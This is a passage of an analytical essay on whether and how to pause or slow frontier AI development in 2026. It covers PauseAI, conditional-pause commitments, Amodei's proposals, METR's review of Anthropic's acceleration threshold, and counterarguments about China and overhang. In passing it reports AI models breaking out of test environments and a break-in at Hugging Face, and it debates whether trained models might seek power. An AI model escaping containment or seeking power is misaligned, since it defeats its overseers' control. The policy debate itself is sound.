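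The events of 2026 support Elmore only in part. According to Formosa Deportiva, volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These volunteers could join PauseAI because campaigners had spent three years building it. But the news seems to have persuaded many people whom the campaigning had not.

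Street protests have grown less dramatically. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts a London march in February 2026, before the incidents, at about 300 people, up from a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer. In November, after the incidents, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* still reported only "hundreds".

Elmore's argument is about when to campaign, so someone could accept all of it without wanting a pause now. Campaigners could ask today for a pause that starts when AI reaches some threshold. The public would hear about the danger and the remedy just as early as if campaigners asked for an immediate pause.

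### What would stop, and who would stop it

The most common complaint about Grace's post was that "pause now" could mean many things. Governments could ban training runs above a certain size, stop the building of data centers, or forbid any improvement in what models can do. Readers also wanted to know what would end the pause, and whether the final law would exempt the intelligence agencies. One reader defended Grace by treating her post as a challenge to people who would want a pause later, of whatever kind, to give a good reason for not wanting it now. That reading is fair, but it leaves her without a proposal specific enough for anyone to estimate its downsides.

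PauseAI proposes halting work on general AI models that have more than a trillion parameters, use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, or are likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Regulators could still approve particular training runs if developers showed that the runs were safe. The pause would last until experts and the public broadly agreed that developers could build such systems safely. Proposals like this can become dated quickly. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so the halt would cover every attempt to improve on them.

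PauseAI shares Karnofsky's worry that politicians might settle for a partial pause that is worse than none. It tries to prevent this by being clear and consistent about what it wants, but that seems unlikely to stop Congress from settling for one.

Grace's case is much stronger if all countries pause than if only one does. One reader pointed out that people who talk about a limited supply of pausing usually mean the leader's head start over its rivals. Practice doesn't restore a head start, so Grace's answer about building the machinery for pausing doesn't address this version of the argument. An international pause, however, wouldn't use up anyone's lead. Elmore says Shulman told her he had meant to warn against unilateral pauses, which fits the exception he made for a binding international agreement.

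A simple model in Grace's 2022 essay helps to show why the two cases differ. Two players each own ten units of property, and either can build powerful AI for one unit. If only one of them builds it, that player takes everything the other has. Without any risk of catastrophe, building is always the better choice. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. On average, a player can now expect these gains or losses:

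| | If the other player builds | If the other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the other player does. With these numbers, that holds for any risk of catastrophe between 45% and 90%. A player should always build if the risk is lower and never build if it is higher.

Grace chose the numbers only as an illustration, and human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of a project. If a catastrophe cost each player 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%, while the upper one would stay at 90%. Even at a modest risk, then, each player would want to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But each would still build if it expected the other to build, and stopping alone would be the worst option. The model therefore supports an agreement that both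 sides can verify, but gives a country little reason to stop first.

Some supporters of an early pause have adjusted their demands accordingly. At a march in San Francisco in July 2026, protesters asked the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if every other major company credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, called this demand elegant and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

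### Slowing down without choosing a moment

Another proposal, posted online after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, is for governments to slow AI development by law, so that about as much progress as AI made in 2025 would take five to ten years. The slowdown would start as soon as possible and continue until someone built superintelligence. This is meant to avoid the question of when to pause, since nobody would have to identify the last safe moment or decide when it was safe to resume. Safety researchers would also keep getting somewhat better models to study, which they might need.

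METR's figures give an idea of how drastic this would be. During 2025, the time horizon of leading models grew from one hour to five hours and 20 minutes, or about 2.4 doublings. Spreading that growth over five to ten years would mean one doubling every two to four years, compared with one every 3.6 months in late 2026. Leading models, which can now do 27-hour tasks, would not be able to do tasks of about 144 hours until the 2030s.

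The proposal also appeals to people who don't expect extinction. If AI is going to replace most office workers, a slower transition gives them time to retrain and gives governments time to arrange an income for those who can't. Students could also choose a degree with some idea of which jobs will exist when they graduate.

Critics replied that a pause would bring most of these benefits too, and that governments could end it and proceed slowly if researchers turned out to need better models. They also thought a pause would be simpler to enforce. An inspector can check whether a large training run is taking place, but would find it much harder to check that the whole field is advancing at a tenth of its former speed. Rules could limit developers' computing power, perhaps with chips that detect training, but developers could use better algorithms to get more out of the same chips.

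Choosing how fast AI should advance also requires some of the knowledge that the proposal is meant not to need. If AI becomes uncontrollable at a level only slightly above today's, even a very slow advance will reach that level, possibly before anyone understands the systems well enough. One critic would therefore advance AI in steps, stopping after each one until scientists broadly agreed that they understood the most powerful existing systems.

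## The case for preparing the means now and slowing when a set condition is met

A conditional pause is one way to decide when to stop AI development. Companies and governments promise now to stop when an agreed condition is met, and they build whatever they need to keep that promise.

People who disagree about the danger of AI can still agree on a condition for halting its development. Suppose a halt would cost a country $100 billion and the condition is that AI systems do AI research without people. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of this happening within three years expects a commitment to halt to cost about $5 billion, far less than a halt today. Someone who puts the chance at 80% expects the commitment to bring a halt at about the right time. Both could vote for the same law, so a conditional pause needs less alarm now than an immediate one.

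Preparation should also shorten the time between alarm and stopping. Officials can work out what counts as stopping, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries before a stop is needed. This would reduce Grace's worry that stopping takes too long, and the pause would still fall in the dangerous period, when Shulman thinks a month of delay is most valuable. But it works only if the warning sign appears early enough, and if people keep their promise to stop when they have more to lose by keeping it.

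### From company promises to calls for a brake

AI companies were the first to promise to slow down if a set condition was met. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year.

Most of these policies were rough, and Karnofsky (2024) defended their roughness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He thought research on the risks could take decades to mature, which was too long to wait. He compared the policies, which he calls if-then commitments, to the first version of a software product. The policies are vague and thinly justified, but a company can try one, notice problems and improve it. He wanted critics to look less at rigour and more at how often companies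 revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions listed in them.

Rewriting a policy whenever the company learns something is a good way to learn, but such a policy isn't binding, because the company can also rewrite it when it becomes expensive to follow.

By June 2026 the companies were also asking for a way to slow the whole industry. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, as Quartz reports. They asked only for the option, although Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industry-wide pause and noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, they thought a useful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that one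 company stopping alone would mainly change which company led. They also listed what such a pause still lacked, including rules on what would start and end it and someone to check that developers complied.

OpenAI followed on 8 June with *Built for broad benefit*, by its chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years and wanted an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder.

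### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, shortly after the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI could greatly improve the future, but that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society may need the option to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone.

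The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The total later reached 1,324, by Willison's count. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Elon Musk's AI company was missing, and quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's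 AI staff. These shares are small, but the signatories included many of the most senior researchers.

Comments on the letter show that a conditional request can draw support from people who would hardly have agreed to ask for an immediate pause. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a careful plan to one improvised in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, in the near future.

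But the signatories were able to agree partly because the letter left so much out. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to AI systems breaking out of tests or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous and thinks it had to be, to attract so many signatures. The signatories will still have to choose a condition, and may then find that they disagree.

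### Amodei's plan

That September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. But he called current models a gold mine for safety research and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Shulman's argument for waiting, except that Amodei believes the time to slow down has come.

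In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out a possible law that would cover only developers at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they started training it, when they began using it internally and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it for dangers such as hacking, loss of control and help with bioweapons. If the risk was unacceptable, regulators could block the model's training, internal use or release, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains.

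In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing with the power to block a release. Extending that power to training and internal use closes a large gap, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one.

His most specific proposal would require a company that finished a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next generation. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine the model before then. A regulator could extend the wait, and the company could use the model for safety work in the meantime. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

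METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much a wait would slow progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI is responsible for about 0.8 of the increase, so losing all of that help would cut the pace by about 40%. A wait would cut it by less, since researchers could keep using their previous model.

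The proposal is a fairly mild limit on the speed of AI development. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Sanders would ban superintelligence, replied that the law must forbid AI too powerful for humans to control.

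### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, objects from the other side. He accuses the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve the industry, for example by winning rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025 (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*) and again after the November plan (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

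Sacks gave his reasons in a post that September, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow it by slowing themselves, without anyone's permission, an antitrust exemption or a new approval process. He argued that slowing down would even benefit them commercially, because customers want reliable systems and the companies could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. If they refused to slow down until they got the regulations they wanted, he wrote, people would know that their aim had always been to get those regulations.

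Clark had answered the earlier charge by saying that simple rules, with thresholds that protect start-ups, could help the whole industry. He compared such rules to food and medicine labels. Amodei's plan would also exempt small companies, so it is hard to see as an attack on start-ups, though it could still burden a large competitor that was catching up.

Amodei says it isn't enough for companies to slow down voluntarily, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He also says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A leader could therefore slow down alone for only a few months.

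Sacks is right that a few months are worth having and that companies can take them without a law. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose almost 16% that day. The rise may have had other causes, but investors didn't panic. His suspicion about motives matters less, because a rule can be profitable for Anthropic and also make the public safer. The rule should be judged by its effects.

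### What a working condition needs

A condition first needs a measurable threshold. Training computation is easy to count but becomes a poor guide to capability as algorithms improve. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability itself. In one version, a model that reached a certain level could go no further until its developer showed evidence of specific safety properties, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He leaves the levels for a regulator to set.

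A law that set a level for slowing AI development would also have to say how certain a regulator must be that the level had been reached. Suppose a law required a halt once AI progress had doubled in speed. METR's best estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is about a factor of 2, but METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A regulator who needed to be nearly certain would let the company continue, while one who acted on a reasonable chance would stop it. Unless the law settled this in advance, people would argue about it when the most money was at stake.

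Whoever judges whether the condition has been met also needs to be independent of the company and able to see the evidence. Anthropic's public document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave the speed-up as 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone judging only by released models would have noticed the change later.

Independence is harder to arrange, because a judge that relies on a company's cooperation may hesitate to offend it. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research.

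Amodei proposes placing evaluators permanently inside each company, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and OpenAI made the same promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

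The commitment has to state what will happen and who will decide. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company is keeping its word, because the condition depends on its leaders' judgment. A compulsory 60-day wait is much easier to check, although someone must still decide which models are capable enough to trigger it.

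Finally, each developer needs to know that its rivals are complying. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws urged the leading companies to coordinate the pace of development. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to permit cooperation on safety.

Checking on other countries is much harder. Favaro and Clark thought it would take something like Cold War arms treaties, and the Council on Foreign Relations calls it extremely complex. A waiting period may be the hardest rule to verify from abroad. A large training run is hard to hide, but a company that secretly used its newest model for research would look no different from outside. Inspectors would have to see records of what staff had asked the model to do, and neither the US nor China is likely to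 show these to the other.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has offered a starting point for negotiations. His office announced in a statement of 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". Governments would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would also cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would be useful parts of a conditional pause, but Burnham has proposed no threshold at which anyone would have to slow down. He also wants international principles before a British law on AI, so Britain may not bind its own developers soon.

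### Anthropic's threshold, November 2026

Anthropic's safety policy has since provided a real test. It includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up.

Anthropic had been assessing this danger in its own work for months, and METR had been reviewing its assessments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The company had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence. In a November review, METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI progress at the company was accelerating.

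On 5 November, METR published its own estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on her reading of the policy (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

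On a favourable reading, Anthropic used its policy as a conditional pause is meant to be used. The policy allowed the company to act on an expectation, so it could declare the threshold met before the danger had fully arrived. A less generous reading is that the company avoided admitting that its current models had already crossed the threshold. Either way, it made the announcement only after outsiders had published a figure that pointed to the same conclusion.

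No halt followed. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold its shares on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay. It moved the start of training for the next model from November to January and could last longer if safety work fell short. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to join them. The company had also begun the 14-day trial and restricted access to its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued.

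These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race. But Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and attributed the delay to a wish to meet a higher standard of safety. Nothing suggests that the threshold obliged Anthropic to delay training. As a test of a conditional pause, the episode was therefore disappointing, because the company reached its condition and then chose for itself how to respond.

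### When the company is its own judge

The main objection to conditional pauses is that the people who set the threshold and decide what it means are often those who would lose the most by stopping. Without lying, a company can choose a vague threshold, ask its staff a question likely to get the answer it wants, or decide that a worrying result needs more study. Each of these choices may seem reasonable to the people making it.

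Anthropic's record supports the objection, since METR found its February report poorly supported and the estimate in its August report too low. The record also counts slightly against the objection, because Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's conclusion.

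A law would help if it gave the decision to slow down to someone other than the AI companies. Mowshowitz doubts that compulsory risk reports would do much by themselves, because a determined company could meet every requirement while revealing little. A regulator with its own experts and the power to stop training would be much harder to evade, and this part of Amodei's plan deals most directly with the objection.

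Preparing the means now is the part of this plan that needs the most support. Voters and politicians may accept a distant condition more readily than a pause today, but they would still have to create the regulator before the condition was met, and companies would have to give up control of their most valuable work. The Trump administration has instead encouraged companies to police themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Until that changes, the companies will decide what their own thresholds mean, and outside evaluators will depend on them for evidence.

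## The case that slowing AI would do more harm than good

The Trump administration wants to leave the pace of AI to its developers. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers also oppose a slowdown, including several who accept that AI could be very dangerous. They think governments would manage a slowdown badly, which could be worse than not slowing AI at all.

### The record of past fears

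People have feared most big changes, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks they were usually wrong to block them. In *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), he writes that nearly every huge change of the last few centuries was unprecedented in some respect, so the fact that AI is unprecedented means little. Opponents often blocked a change in their own region for a while, and on average those regions did badly. Hanson accepts that each change probably risked huge losses, but he wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than the others before resisting it. If he is right, widespread fear of AI is weak evidence of danger, because people also feared changes that turned out well.

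Hanson doesn't find such reasons in the usual list of differences. He denies that AI systems are an alien species, since developers train them on human writing. He sees them as our descendants, who will inherit much of our culture, disagree with us and win conflicts with us. He admits that they might kill us but doesn't expect it. He favors insuring workers against job loss and using legal liability to discourage the worst outcomes.

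One of Hanson's readers replied that his evidence comes from regional bans, where people could see how other regions fared. A global pause would leave no other regions to compare with. This difference weakens Hanson's analogy, because a region that bans something suffers partly by falling behind its neighbours, and no region would fall behind in a global pause. But people would also find it harder to notice if a global pause was a mistake.

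The record also contains only changes that humanity survived, because nobody would be here to count one that caused extinction. Hanson's word "expect" sets a low standard, since people shouldn't expect extinction even if its chance is one in ten.

Nora Belrose likewise puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she points out that governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI carries a significant risk has already met much of the burden.

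### The people a delay would hurt

About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would eventually prevent most of those deaths, as Bostrom hopes, delaying it by a year could result in tens of millions more deaths. A delay would also postpone any economic gains, which could be enormous if AI learned to do most human work.

As in Bostrom's timing model, though, a delay can be worth it even for people alive today if it makes extinction less likely. There are about 8.2 billion people, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million of them on average. A one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. With the higher death rate in Bostrom's model, the reduction would have to be more than about 2.5 points.

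A pause on frontier training would also leave existing models available for medical research. And better AI would not produce cures immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* itself predicts that systems just short of AGI would have little quick effect on death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

Scott Alexander worries about a much longer delay. In a 2023 post for Astral Codex Ten, he guessed that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of disaster or steep decline within a century, most likely from engineered diseases. These personal guesses are an argument against giving up advanced AI permanently, but a much weaker one against waiting a few years. Alexander thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

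### The China argument

President Trump opposes a slowdown mainly because of China. The day after Amodei called for one in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the US was ahead and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also expected winning to help with the risks. In NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he says China would gain most if the US slowed down.

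Opponents of a slowdown argue that the most capable AI will bring military and economic power and that China will keep developing it whatever the US does, so an American slowdown would give that power to a rival. Belrose adds that every country would have a strong incentive to stay out of a treaty on AI or to sign it and cheat. She doesn't think the ban on chemical weapons shows that such a treaty could work, because AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons.

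How much harm a slowdown would do depends on the size of the American lead. Later that month, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, the US would still be ahead after a delay like Amodei's 60 to 90 days, but a unilateral two-year pause would erase the lead.

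There is less evidence on whether China would slow down too. Xi said at the summit that AI should be "always under human control", as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. But China's foreign ministry had criticised fearmongering about AI, and neither statement was an offer to slow down. The two governments agreed only to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, so the summit didn't test whether Xi would accept a mutual slowdown. Afterwards Trump said China wanted to stop American progress, which seems to conflict with his earlier claim that China agreed with him.

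Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, hoped that people in China would see the same dangers and agree to slow down together. David Manheim, who supported a pause in the 2023 debate, pointed out that treaties have limited nuclear weapons, which are also extremely valuable to armies. Both points depend on countries reaching an agreement, so neither is a reason for one country to slow down alone.

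The China argument also assumes that whoever builds the strongest AI will control it. If nobody can control it, building it first offers no protection. Trump rejects that possibility. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he told a conference by phone that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". He was speaking to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Huang also considers the risks overblown. Sacks would let companies slow down voluntarily, but that would reduce the US lead as much as a compulsory slowdown, so fear of China can't be his whole reason for opposing rules.

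### Learning from stronger models

Belrose thinks a pause would damage safety research. Researchers make AI safer by trial and error, watching a model misbehave, correcting it and checking the result. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought developers could already align those models pretty well, so researchers would have had little left to learn from them.

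Belrose cites the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked mostly on theory, and she thinks the results were poor and sometimes misleading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in that work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Daniel Filan, another participant in the debate, replied that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had described something like the direction of modern alignment research.

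Belrose is also more optimistic than most campaigners about current methods. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. She argues that a secret plan to kill people wouldn't improve a model's score, so training would tend to remove it. Critics answered that training rewards planning and gathering knowledge, and that a model good at both might work out for itself that power is useful.

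Her comparison with the years before 2020 doesn't fit a pause today. Researchers would keep their current models, which can do far more than GPT-4 and have broken out of test environments, so they would have plenty of misbehaviour to study.

A reader of *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from August 2026, suggested asking whether several years of experiments on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have produced methods that would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, a pause to study today's models could be very valuable. If not, lessons from one model may not carry over to much stronger ones, and researchers would be badly prepared for the first really dangerous system with or without a pause. Belrose could answer that lessons carry over when the increase in capability is small but not when it is large, and she fears that a pause would replace many small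 increases with one large one.

### Overhang

AI improves because companies spend more on computing, chips get better and researchers find better training methods. If a pause stops only the largest training runs, chips and training methods can keep improving, and developers can use all the accumulated improvements, called an overhang, when the pause ends. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power at the end of a ten-year pause.

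To see why that might be harmful, suppose AI will become dangerous after three more years of progress at its present speed, and governments pause it for three years now. The outcome depends on how fast it advances afterwards:

| | Years until AI is dangerous | Years spent studying models stronger than today's |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 3 | 3 |
| Pause, then full catch-up within six months | 3.5 | 0.5 |
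| Pause, then progress at twice the old speed | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Pause, then progress at the old speed | 6 | 3 |

With full catch-up, researchers gain three years with today's models but lose two and a half years with stronger ones. They end up worse off if they learn more than 1.2 times as much in a year with stronger models as in a year with today's. If progress only doubles in speed, they end up worse off only if they learn more than twice as much. If progress resumes at its old speed, they gain three years with today's models without losing any time with stronger ones.

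*Against “argument from overhang risk”* gives reasons to expect AI development to catch up only partly after a pause. A pause would reduce investment in research, demand for advanced chips and the number of people entering the field. Some projects also have to wait for others to finish, so they might take nearly as long after a pause as they would have without one.

One reader disagreed and calculated a much larger jump. In a three-year pause, three new generations of chips, each four times better, would multiply computing power by 64. If methods improved as much, the combined gain would be 4,096-fold, and if companies also doubled their spending every year, it would be about 32,000-fold. But at Belrose's rate, chips would improve only about 2.3-fold in three years, so the estimate depends heavily on the reader's assumptions about chips.

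By the same numbers, governments could shrink the overhang by freezing chips as well as training, which would cut the reader's total from 32,000 to about 500. If they also stopped research on training methods, it would fall to eight, all from higher spending. Regulators could spread out even that increase by letting developers scale up in steps. Belrose replies that chips are politically hard to restrict because they have so many other uses, and that she doesn't trust governments to end a pause so carefully.

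There is little historical evidence that a technology fully catches up to its old trend after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and a rapid return to the old trend followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't improve significantly until 1963, when builders put jet engines in cars. The record then rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again.

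A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may be unusual, because computing power might limit its progress and will get cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to dismiss overhang, the faster progress that could follow a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts something between full catch-up and progress at the old speed.

### Whether a pause would end

Overhang is mainly a danger if a pause ends suddenly. Other opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. People blame a regulator when something it approved causes an accident, but seldom when its rules prevent a cure or a power plant from existing. Regulators so have more reason to tighten rules than to loosen them, which is one cause of the "regulatory ratchet". The coalition that won a ban will also probably still exist when the ban is due to end, while the restricted industry will have less money to fight an extension.

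Hanson says that history has no example of a committee that held back a change until it looked safe and then allowed it. Genetic engineering is close to a counterexample. In 1974 scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of these have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

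Nuclear power is the usual example of the ratchet. American nuclear capacity has hardly grown since about 1990. Alexander wrote in 2023 that the US had had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, but had also built no nuclear plants until 2023. Both claims are too strong, because a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, although it released little radiation, and after 1975 utilities opened dozens of reactors they had already ordered.

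Regulation is only part of the explanation. AI Impacts describes how construction costs fell in the 1960s and then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance. France also has a nuclear safety regulator, yet it gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

The US never paused nuclear power, so its record is better evidence about strict approval rules than about temporary bans. Germany is a closer match. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut its oldest reactors for what was supposed to be three months and never restarted them, though an earlier government had already planned to give up nuclear power.

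A pause on AI would face much stronger pressure to end than limits on building nuclear reactors did. Utilities that couldn't build reactors could burn coal or gas, but nothing else would bring AI companies the profits they expect from stronger AI. Legislators could also set the pause to expire unless they renewed it.

But they might keep renewing it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to getting into cold water. A swimmer can sincerely intend to go in and still keep putting it off. People in charge of a launch might do the same, especially if they were healthy enough to wait.

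### Incentives during a pause

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports a conversation with antra, an alignment researcher at Anima Labs who thinks AI is advancing too fast but expects a pause to make things worse. Few outsiders now try to invent better training methods, because they assume the leading companies will find them first. If a law held those companies back, outsiders would have a chance to overtake them, and money and talent would move into secret research. AI would be useful even if kept secret, whereas a nuclear weapon deters nobody until others know about it. Anyone who thought politicians would never lift the pause would also have less reason to wait. Antra expects controls on training to fail within three or four years, and fears that restrictions would teach AI systems to treat humans as opponents.

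A critic answered that nobody can hide a data center that uses several gigawatts. Antra replied that research on better methods needs far less power, though still many megawatts and billions of dollars. The critic said that companies already look for better methods whenever it pays, so a pause wouldn't make that research more profitable. That may be true of the leading companies, but it doesn't address antra's point about outsiders. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects as methods improved. Even on antra's estimate, a two-year pause could hold.

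Antra thinks any one of these weaknesses would make a pause unworkable. Another reader replied that the weaknesses aren't independent, because governments frightened enough to agree on a pause would also be more willing to enforce it.

Some of the disagreement is about values. Antra sees good in futures where humans lose power but many kinds of minds flourish, and Hanson expects our AI descendants to win their conflicts with us. Many supporters of a pause want one to prevent these outcomes, so they have reason to give less weight to both writers' conclusions, though not to their points about cheating.

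### Bostrom's list of ways a pause could misfire

Two of the 14 dangers on Bostrom's list concern credibility: people may stop listening after a pause that came too early, or after warnings that no catastrophe followed. The other 12 fall into four groups:

| Source of the harm | Bostrom's examples | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Work continues elsewhere | Research moves to less careful countries or goes underground; armies are exempt and take over AI; countries cheat on a treaty or fight over accusations of cheating | A treaty can cover military projects, and inspectors can find the largest data centers |
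| Rules do damage | Paperwork crowds out real safety work; the means of enforcing a pause make government more totalitarian | Independent testing can replace paperwork, and treaties usually fail by being too weak |
| The campaign provokes a reaction | Countries race harder; AI companies sideline safety researchers; some campaigners become violent | Countries are racing already, and several heads of AI companies now support a slowdown |
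| Time passes | The economy suffers and people fight over what is left; existing dangers last longer; an overhang builds up; the pause becomes permanent | Existing AI stays in use, governments can limit chips too, and the law can have an end date |

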